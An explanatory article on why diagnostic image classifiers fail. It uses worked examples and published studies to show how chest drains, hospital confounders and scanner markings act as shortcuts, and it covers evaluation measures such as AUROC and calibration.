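# Why diagnostic image classifiers fail: artefacts in scans, rare diseases and scarce labels

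## What a diagnostic image classifier is and how it is scored

A diagnostic image classifier is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a magnified photograph of a mole, and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that it shows each disease the program covers. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers fit these weights to a collection of already diagnosed images rather than setting them by hand. Hospitals can use the output to move urgent scans up a radiologist's reading list or as a second opinion.

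Fitting can go well by the usual measures and still produce a program that detects the wrong thing. Besides signs of disease, medical images can contain tubes, pacemakers, pen marks, rulers, lettering and the noise of a particular scanner. An artefact is anything of this sort that is visible or measurable in the image but is not a sign of the disease.

The disease discussed most often in this literature is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray the sign can be faint, sometimes only a thin line where the edge of the lung has come away from the ribs. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube passed between the ribs to let the air out, and the tube is usually much easier to see than the line. *PRISM*, a paper on editing chest X-rays by computer (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025), notes that drains also remove blood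 and fluid. A patient with a drain therefore does not necessarily have a pneumothorax. Sample reports in *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) include examples of each without the other: one describes a chest tube still in place and no pneumothorax, and another describes a pneumothorax after a biopsy and mentions no tube.

### From pixels to a probability

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used a convolutional network, the standard type at the time, which receives each X-ray as a grid of 320 by 320 brightness values. The first layer slides small filters over the grid. Each filter is a small table of weights that multiplies the pixels beneath it and adds up the results, which gives a high value wherever the image contains, for example, an edge at a certain angle. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so their values represent larger and more complicated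 patterns. Near the end, the network typically averages each pattern's values over the whole image, which preserves how strongly the pattern appeared but discards most of the information about where. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these averages for each of 14 findings and converts each sum to a number from 0 to 1.

Training sets the weights. Take one image and one disease, let *y* be 1 if the label is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let *p* be the network's output. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy:

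L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

With natural logarithms, a diseased image that scores 0.9 costs 0.11 and one that scores 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training searches for the weights θ that make the average penalty over all *n* labelled images as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i. This is called empirical risk minimisation, "empirical" because the average runs over the available examples and not over future patients. In practice, the training program takes a small batch of images (16 in CheXpert), calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty on that batch, shifts each weight slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch.

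The formula contains only pixels, labels and weights. It has no term for where in the image the evidence lies or whether a doctor would accept it. Suppose 10% of the training images show pneumothorax, and a ward's initials appear in the corner of half of those images but only 5% of the rest. A network that ignores the image and outputs 0.10 every time has an average penalty of 0.325. A network that detects only the initials, and outputs 0.53 when they are present and 0.06 when they are absent, has an average penalty of 0.259, which is a fifth lower even though the network uses no information from the lungs.

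So training strengthens the weights that respond to the initials, just as it would strengthen those that respond to the edge of a collapsed lung. Kumar and colleagues likewise write that misleading patterns "are not penalized when optimizing the training objective". The link between the initials and the disease is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold where a hospital later uses the model. A decision rule that relies on such a link is called a shortcut.

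### The measures of performance

Take 1,000 invented chest X-rays, 100 of them with pneumothorax, and a classifier that for simplicity gives only four different scores.

| Score | With pneumothorax | Without pneumothorax | Share with pneumothorax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| 0.20 | 15 | 210 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 600 | 1% |
| All images | 100 | 900 | 10% |

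The prevalence, the share of cases that have the disease, is 10%. To act on the scores, a hospital needs a threshold. At 0.5, the classifier flags the top two rows, or 170 images. Its sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, 810 out of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, 80 out of 170, or 47%. More than half of the alarms are therefore false despite the 90% specificity, and that share grows as the disease gets rarer. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 67%.

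Accuracy is a poor measure here. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier labels 890 of the 1,000 images correctly, while a program that called every patient healthy would label 900 correctly.

Most papers instead report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one. The cases in the table form 90,000 such pairs, and the diseased case scores higher in 82,325 of them (counting ties as half), so the AUROC is 0.91. Random scoring would give 0.5. Wang and colleagues' best network reached 0.79 for pneumothorax and only 0.56 for lung masses.

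AUROC needs no threshold and does not change with prevalence alone, so it is convenient for comparing models. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, object that it hides both the threshold a clinic would have to use and the unequal harms of a missed disease and a false alarm. I can illustrate their objection from the table: if every score is halved, the AUROC is still 0.91, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags nobody.

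Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the scores in the table were well calibrated, about 60% of the images that score 0.60 would have a pneumothorax, but only 27% do. The scores are too high in every row, and together they predict 195 cases when there are 100. Real models can also rank images well but be badly calibrated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal values of an existing model, MedCLIP. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.84 for pneumothorax, but their predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated and overconfident.

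All of these figures are averages over a test set, so they can hide poor performance on a subgroup, such as patients without a drain. If the test images come from the same hospital as the training images, the ward's initials appear in both, and the shortcut raises the test score as well as the training score. External validation avoids this problem by testing the model on data from a hospital that supplied no training data.

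### The public image collections

Most published work on chest X-rays uses images from four public collections, each from a single hospital or research centre. Skin research relies heavily on the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of clinics and companies.

| Collection | Images | Patients | Origin | Source of labels | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
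| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | Software applied to radiologists' reports | Pneumothorax, 4.7% of images |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 65,240 | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | Software applied to reports | Pneumothorax, 9.2% of training studies |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 65,379 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | Two programs applied to reports | Pneumothorax, about 4% of training studies |
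| PadChest | More than 160,000 | About 67,000 | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | Pneumothorax, about 0.4% of the images Pedersen and colleagues used |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 | 2,056 | Six centres on three continents | Biopsy for melanomas; mostly follow-up or expert opinion for benign lesions | Melanoma, 1.8% of images |

ChestX-ray14 began as ChestX-ray8, with 108,948 images and eight diseases, before Wang and colleagues extended it. They used software to extract labels from radiology reports because labelling the images requires medical training, which rules out computer vision's usual cheap method of paying members of the public. The other chest collections also took their labels from reports, and the software makes mistakes. In the version of ChestX-ray14 that Pedersen and colleagues used, pneumothorax appears in 3.1%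 of the images in the official training set and 10.4% of those in the official test set.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues gathered the MIMIC-CXR studies from patients admitted to the emergency department (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, 2019). Some of the images carry the name of an intensive-care unit, but Rafferty and colleagues' description of the collection as intensive-care data is too narrow. Support devices, such as tubes, lines, drains and pacemakers, are common in these hospital populations. In CheXpert's training set, 56% of studies are labelled as showing them, about six times as many as are labelled as showing a pneumothorax.

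Unlike the other collections, PadChest was labelled partly by hand. Physicians labelled 27,593 reports, and Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) trained a network on those to label the rest. However, PadChest has very few pneumothoraces. The test set that Pedersen and colleagues set aside contained 82 among 21,770 images, too few for precise estimates once they divided the cases by scanner.

Counts of images in the ISIC archive depend on what is included. *IMA++* (2025) gives a total of over 1.2 million, including more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images, which are taken through a lighted magnifying lens. ISIC itself gives over 500,000 public images of all kinds. A large share of these probably comes from the 2024 release, for which Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues cropped more than 400,000 lesions from whole-body photographs (*The SLICE-3D dataset*, 2024). Studies mostly use the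 yearly competition sets. The 2019 set has 25,331 images, which *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models* sorts by artefact, with 1,158 in the ruler group and 3,550 in the gel-bubble group.

*A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 set, in which pathology reports confirmed every melanoma. Of the benign lesions, 31,118 never had a biopsy. These were labelled benign because experts agreed or because the lesion showed no malignant change for at least six months, which is reasonable clinical practice but weaker evidence than a microscope slide.

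### Three difficulties and two meanings of "text annotation"

Kumar and colleagues name three obstacles to reliable classifiers together: spurious correlations, data imbalance and limited text annotations.

Spurious correlations arise because artefacts are not randomly distributed among patients. Clinicians insert a drain after a diagnosis, and they use mobile X-ray machines for patients who cannot stand. A factor that affects both the look of the image and the likelihood of disease, such as the ward, is called a confounder. Bustos and colleagues warned in 2019 that models rely on tubes, catheters and patient position at the expense of the clinical signs.

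Class imbalance is a large difference between the numbers of diseased and disease-free examples in the training data. The 2020 skin set has 584 melanomas and 32,542 benign lesions, so a program that labelled every lesion benign would be right 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that their network had trouble learning from the diseased images until they gave those images more weight in the penalty.

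Scarce text annotations matter most for models that learn from image-text pairs (images with written descriptions). The CheXpert data that Kumar and colleagues used had only yes-or-no labels, so they generated captions from a template, such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly". These captions contain no more information than the labels, so they omit details such as which side a finding is on, how large it is, or what kind of tube is present.

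In radiology, "text annotation" can mean the written descriptions used for training, which are scarce, or text within the image itself. X-ray machines add letters to the image to record its orientation, the patient's position or the time. Johnson and colleagues call these "burned in" annotations and explain that the machine adds them before the image reaches the hospital's archive, so nobody can recover a clean original. Their software blacked out names and dates but kept radiologically useful text, and some images still contained codes such as "MICU", which identifies a location in the hospital. Burned-in text is an artefact that a classifier might use as a shortcut.

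Many of the studies that first described these faults were published between 2018 and 2021 and examined convolutional networks trained only on labels. Researchers have since tested newer models for such faults, including those in the CLIP family, which learn to match images with text. Pedersen and colleagues cite a test of six such models, all of which performed better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without.

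## Why a classifier learns the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung

A patient arrives short of breath, an X-ray shows air beside the lung (a pneumothorax), and a doctor inserts a chest drain. The hospital takes more X-rays over the following days to check that the lung is re-expanding, and the drain shows in each of them until someone removes it. Reports on these later images often still mention the pneumothorax, so the labelling software marks them as positive. One patient may therefore contribute a single image from before treatment and several from after it. Most of the pneumothorax images in the dataset then contain a drain, and a network can separate them from the rest by detecting either a thin line at the edge of the lung or a thick, bright tube.

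### A rule that ignores the lungs

Take 10,000 invented X-rays from one hospital, 500 of them with pneumothorax.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No pneumothorax | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Share with pneumothorax | 68% | 1% | 5% |

Suppose a program flags every image that contains a drain and no others. Its sensitivity is 80% (400 of 500), because it misses all 100 untreated cases, and its specificity is 98% (9,310 of 9,500). Its accuracy is 97.1%, against 95% for a program that labels every image healthy. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.89.

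This rule lowers the training penalty, as relying on the ward's initials did in the earlier example. If the classifier outputs 0.68 for images with a drain and 0.01 for the others, instead of 0.05 for every image, the average cross-entropy falls from 0.199 to 0.092.

A network that also uses the appearance of the lungs will still use the drain. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain this through calibration. Ordinary training tends to match the predicted probabilities to the observed frequencies in each group, which here are 68% and 1%. A well-calibrated model must therefore start from a different probability in each group before it takes the lungs into account.

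A drain can greatly change the prediction for an individual patient. Suppose that a faint line at the lung's edge is ten times as common in images with a pneumothorax as in images without one, whether or not there is a drain, so that seeing the line multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by ten. With a drain, the odds rise from 400:190 to 4,000:190, a probability of 95%. Without a drain, they rise from 100:9,310 to 1,000:9,310, or 10%. Two patients with identical lungs therefore get different predictions, and a threshold of 50% flags only the one whom a doctor has already treated. Both probabilities are correct for this hospital's images. To reach 50% without a drain, the evidence from the lungs would have to multiply the odds by 93.

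### A radiologist's audit of the errors

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a DenseNet-121, a type of convolutional network. Another researcher had trained the model on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce a well-known published classifier. In an error audit, a radiologist looked for recurring features in the model's false positives and false negatives. Pneumothoraces without a drain were unusually common among the false negatives. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score cases with and without drains separately.

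The overall AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched the published result. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. In the fuller 2020 conference version, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues also compared the groups at a threshold so low that the model flagged half of the disease-free images. Even at that threshold, it missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, against 1% of those with one.

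They report that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If cases with and without drains are compared with the same disease-free images, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the two groups' values. That average would be 0.91 with a share of 80%, but a share of about 60% gives the reported 0.87. Pedersen and colleagues count drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the collection's official test set, or 63%. The 80% figure may therefore be too high for ChestX-ray14 as a whole, though the gap between the groups does not depend on the exact share.

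The untreated cases matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, and an alarm could still change what happens to the patient. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, and the 2019 version calls treated cases "usually benign". The 2020 version drops "usually", which makes the claim seem too strong, since drains can block or slip. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry that a regulator could approve such a model on its overall score, because the test images reflect the patients whom the hospital recorded as having a pneumothorax.

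### Hidden stratification

The general problem is called hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subgroups, and the model performs much worse on some of them than on average. This may happen because a subgroup is rare, its labels are less accurate, or its visual signs are subtle. The fourth possible cause, and the only one that involves a shortcut, is that the subgroup lacks an artefact that usually accompanies the disease.

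Their hip-fracture example has no known artefact. A classifier trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUROC of 0.994 and, at its working threshold, detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. It detected 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist had labelled as subtle and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type. Both rates were significantly below the overall rate, although they amount to only about four and seven missed fractures. It detected 99.6% of severely displaced fractures, which are easy to see. The AUROCs of the subgroups did not differ significantly, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the differences in detection rates.

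To isolate the effect of rarity, the team trained a network to recognise broad categories, such as marine mammals, in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training set, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on marine mammals overall and by 14 on dolphins.

The result most relevant to drains comes from MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. The abnormal images include fractures, worn joints and metal implants. The metal group was smaller than the fracture group and had less accurate labels, yet the network detected metal far better. Its AUROC was 0.98 for metal, 0.91 for abnormalities overall and 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that metal is easier to detect because it is much denser than anything else in the image and so more visible. A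 chest drain is also conspicuous, whereas radiologists commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces.

### Results from other data and models

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the drain comparison with different training data. They trained networks on 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax, and drew each training set three times to see how much the results varied. Two data science students labelled the drains in the CheXpert test images, and Oakden-Rayner supplied the labels for ChestX-ray14. Every test used 300 pneumothorax images and 300 disease-free images without drains, and only the mix of pneumothorax images changed between tests.

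| Training images | CheXpert, drain | CheXpert, no drain | ChestX-ray14, drain | ChestX-ray14, no drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

More data improved performance on both groups but did not close the gap between them. The gap narrowed from about 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and stayed between 0.12 and 0.17 on ChestX-ray14.

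A gap of this kind does not prove that the network uses the drain. Doctors may leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so the cases without drains are probably harder to see. Even a network that ignored drains would then do worse on them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate the gap they found.

In a better test, Kina and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images, with drains in 75% of the pneumothorax cases and a correspondingly small share of the others. They then tested it on aligned cases (pneumothorax with a drain, disease-free without one) and misaligned cases (pneumothorax without a drain, disease-free with one). The AUROC was 0.995 on the aligned cases and 0.226 on the misaligned ones. Difficulty alone cannot explain a value that low, because if untreated pneumothoraces were completely invisible, the network would rank them at random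 against disease-free images and its AUROC would be 0.5. Instead, it ranked a disease-free image with a drain above an untreated pneumothorax about 77% of the time, so the drain, or something that accompanies it, must have raised the image's score.

The experiment used only 100 test images, and software generated most of the CheXpert drain labels. On a second collection, SIIM-ACR, the misaligned AUROC was 0.50. This is weaker evidence, because the value could be the same if the collapsed lung were not visible in the images.

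MedCLIP, the image-text model that Pedersen and colleagues examined, showed a gap of only 0.03 on ChestX-ray14 (0.84 with drains and 0.81 without), but this is weak evidence that newer models have overcome the problem. Their counts suggest that they compared pneumothorax images with drains only to disease-free images with drains, and pneumothorax images without drains only to disease-free images without them. If so, the images in each comparison either all had drains or all lacked them, so drains could not affect the ranking. The drain labels are also doubtful. A detector found drains in 46% of the disease-free test images, which looks far too high, and it missed drains in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye.

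### How an easy feature crowds out a hard one

A network could use the drain and still learn what a collapsed lung looks like. It fails to do so partly because drains are much easier to learn.

In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues had two people with no medical training study medical guides and then label drains in 3,709 pneumothorax images. Both were certain about 3,543 of them. A network trained on their labels reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 against a radiologist's labels. By contrast, for many diseases in the same collection, the labels taken from reports agreed poorly with those of experts who looked at the images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector, also trained on the non-experts' labels, that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card and found every drain in its test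 set. Kina and Petersen's detector did less well, reaching 0.84 on 60 images.

During training, the cross-entropy penalty pushes the network's score for each image up or down with a strength equal to the gap between the label *y* and the current output *p*. For a diseased image (*y* = 1), the strength is 0.95 when the output is 0.05 and falls to 0.05 when the output reaches 0.95. The push acts on the weights for every pattern in the image, regardless of which pattern produced the high output.

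In the example of 10,000 X-rays, assume for simplicity that the edge of the lung is visible in all 500 pneumothorax images and in no others. Every image scores 0.05 at the start, so those 500 images push the weights for the lung edge with a combined strength of 500 × 0.95 = 475. Suppose the network then learns the drain first, because it is easier. The 400 pneumothorax images with drains now score 0.68 and push with a strength of 0.32 each. The 100 without drains score 0.01 and push with a strength of 0.99 each. The total has fallen to about 228, less than half its starting value, before the network has learned anything about lungs.

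Without the 190 disease-free images with drains, every image with a drain would show pneumothorax. The 400 images would then soon score close to 1 and stop influencing training, and the total would drop to 99.

This effect is known as gradient starvation, the gradient being the set of pushes on the weights. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it by giving each feature *i* a strength *sᵢ*, which measures how strongly the feature can drive the output, and letting *zᵢ* be the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

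dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

The paper proves that when two features overlap slightly in the training examples, strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network less responsive to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and an idealised, extremely wide network whose output is almost a linear function of its weights. It gives a reason to expect this starvation in practice, but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in a chest X-ray classifier.

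The paper's experiments use ordinary networks. In one, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The experimenters coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Accuracy was 91% in training and 24% in the test. The same kind of network trained on grey digits reached 73% in the test, close to the 75% maximum that deliberate labelling errors allowed, so this kind of network could learn the shapes. In another experiment, a network classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark. It was right 95% of the time on average but only 40% of the time for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images, a share similar to the 1% for untreated pneumothoraces in the worked example.

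The paper borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, and the training penalty then does nothing to make it learn chess. The arrows do not harm a player who also learns the game.

Kina and Petersen's network relied heavily on the drain but still learned something about the lungs. When they recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without drains, leaving the network itself unchanged, the misaligned AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. This kind of recalibration moves a group's scores up or down but essentially preserves their order within the group. The network must therefore already have been ranking images by the state of the lungs with some success, but the drain had a larger effect on the final score. The aligned AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.73, which is probably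 closer to how well this network could detect a collapsed lung from the lung itself.

It is less clear where in the network the drain begins to dominate. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), which found AUROCs of 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without, measured how many layers a network needs before its answer for an image settles. It found that spurious features appeared in the first layers and early in training, but the usual accuracy and AUROC curves did not reveal them. Pedersen and colleagues, who attached small classifiers to a network that had finished training, saw the drain and no-drain groups separate only from the thirteenth of 16 blocks of layers. Because the methods differ, the results need not conflict, but they do mean that a feature that is easy to learn is not necessarily detected in an early layer.

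### Why a held-out test set does not reveal the fault

The drain, like the ward's initials, is as useful in test images from the same hospital as in the training images. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the 10,000 X-rays for testing, that fifth will contain on average 80 pneumothoraces with a drain, 20 without, and 38 disease-free images with a drain, so predicting pneumothorax from the drain will work as well as before. A larger test set would only make the estimates more precise. Keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split is good practice for other reasons, but it doesn't change the proportions either.

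The test can even give the wrong model a higher score. Suppose a second program uses only the lungs in the image and detects 70% of pneumothoraces, treated or not, at 95% specificity. It finds 70 of the 100 untreated cases, while the drain rule finds none. But its AUROC is 0.83 and its accuracy is 93.8%, both lower than the drain rule's. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on held-out images will keep the drain rule.

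Testing on images from another hospital is a limited way to detect reliance on drains, because other hospitals also treat pneumothorax with them. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues moved their largest models from CheXpert to ChestX-ray14, the AUROC fell by about 0.04 for cases with drains and 0.11 for cases without. This is what one would expect if recognising drains carried over to new images better than whatever the networks had learned about lungs, although the two sets of images may also differ in difficulty. The fall in overall AUROC, from 0.81 to 0.74, was enough to reveal a problem but not its cause. Identifying the cause required a record of which images contained a drain.

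### Is the drain not legitimate evidence?

One could object that a drain is evidence of a pneumothorax, and that a doctor who saw one would draw the same conclusion. In the example, the presence of a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 40. A classifier that ignored drains would give less accurate probabilities for this hospital's images.

A chest drain is useful evidence that a patient has, or recently had, a pneumothorax, so it can help a researcher find past cases in an archive. But a hospital that uses a classifier to move urgent scans up the reading list wants to find pneumothoraces that nobody has noticed. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a drain only after they have noticed it, so a classifier that relies on drains would detect cases they already know about.

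The same images can be relabelled to match that purpose, so that only the 100 untreated cases count as positive and the other 9,900 images as negative. The AUROC of the same drain rule then falls from 0.89 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

A milder objection is that a model could use the drain and still read the lungs well. Such a model would rank untreated patients correctly among themselves, and the harm would come from applying one threshold to everybody, as with the two patients who had identical lungs but scores of 0.95 and 0.10. For patients who already have a drain, doctors usually need to know whether any air remains, and the presence of the drain can't help the model determine that because all of these patients have one.

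## Checking a dataset for markings, scanners and site differences

A developer can look for most artefacts before training a classifier, using only the images, their labels and whatever the hospital recorded about each scan. The audit consists of five checks:

- List where each image came from, and why somebody took it and included it.
- Count the images with and without the disease for each hospital, ward, scanner, view, date and device.
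- Train a network to predict the source of each image instead of the disease.
- Cover the part of the image that a doctor would examine, and see whether a network can still predict the disease.
- Look at a sample of the images.

The checks cannot replace one another, because each can miss problems. For example, a developer cannot count disease cases by scanner if nobody recorded the scanner, and a person looking at the images may not see differences between scanners that a network can detect.

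### Where the images came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained classifiers on X-rays from two collections, one containing only patients with COVID-19 and the other only patients without it. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers the same way to find out what they learn.

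The positive images in Dataset I came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific publications. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, which predates the pandemic. Dataset II was a fairer combination because its 1,596 positive images (from BIMCV-COVID-19+) and 96,270 negative images (from PadChest) came from the same region of Spain, and one research team had published both collections. Even so, the negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the positive ones came from several hospitals.

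A DenseNet-121 trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II showed the same pattern in reverse, so drawing both classes from one region had not solved the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap in simpler models, which they tested in case a large network learns irrelevant detail more readily. The gap also remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted visible signs in the lungs. They checked this because many of the Spanish patients had tested positive without such signs.

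DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to see what the network responded to. Radiographers mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter or metal token, called a laterality marker, and the style of marker differed between the collections. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The log odds of COVID-19, log(p / (1 − p)), fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network could respond strongly to a marker, but not how often a marker determined its prediction.

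A developer could have predicted this fault from a list of sources alone, because each source supplied only one label. It is also the hardest fault to fix later. Some training methods push a network to ignore the source of an image, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods cannot work here, since ignoring the source would also mean ignoring the label.

The list should include why someone marked an image as well as why it was taken. A dermatologist may outline a suspicious mole in ink before removing it, so ink can become more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues published a test of how such ink affects a network's diagnoses in *JAMA Dermatology*. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network in that test diagnosed several harmless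 moles as melanoma when there was ink next to them, and that its specificity dropped significantly.

Polesie and colleagues trained a network to separate invasive melanomas from those confined to the outermost layer of skin, and kept images with surgical markings in their set of 1,551 melanomas. They thought the markings would matter less for this task because every lesion needed removal, and they did not believe that dermatologists marked invasive tumours more often. That is plausible, but a count of the marked images in each class would be better evidence.

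### Counting the disease in each group

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH Clinical Center and 1.0% in Indiana. They attribute the difference partly to patients, because most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of people too unstable to travel to the radiology department. They also attribute it partly to labels, because the labelling software for that hospital counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

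When pneumonia rates differ this much between hospitals, a pooled test is misleading. A program that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUROC of 0.86 on the two hospitals' combined test set. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in that set and only 20% of the other images. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.93 on the combined set, but 0.81 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.73 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because it also compares images from different hospitals, and the network could rank most of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

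To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall, 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on new images with the same split and on the Indiana images. The second column below is calculated from the prevalences.

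| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from knowing the hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

When the prevalences were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. As the prevalences grew further apart, it did better at those hospitals but not in Indiana. It may have become worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because the Indiana collection has only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence intervals extend about 0.09 either side of each estimate.

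Developers also need to break the counts down by department within each hospital. Among portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Department would therefore still be a confounder in a dataset from that hospital alone.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined many more variables than location. They had 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them with a fracture, and 19 variables describing the patient or the hospital's procedures, such as a recent fall, the scanner model, the technician and whether the doctor had ordered the scan as a priority. Fifteen of the 19 were associated with fracture. A model that used only the procedural variables predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for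 a model that used only the image. Adding the image to the procedural variables brought no improvement.

They then compared fractures with increasingly similar fracture-free images, always using the same image model:

| How the fracture-free test images were chosen | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar in all recorded patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar in patient facts and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

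The last value is indistinguishable from chance. The model had apparently detected very little of the fracture itself and had relied on image features that accompany certain patients, scanners and procedures. This may be partly because the model was weak. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs to convert each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, then fitted a simple statistical model to them. Those numbers might not capture a fine crack in a bone. When they applied the same kind of matching to a hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so process variables associated with a disease do not always ruin a classifier. But that dataset had fewer facts available for matching, so the result rules out fewer possible shortcuts.

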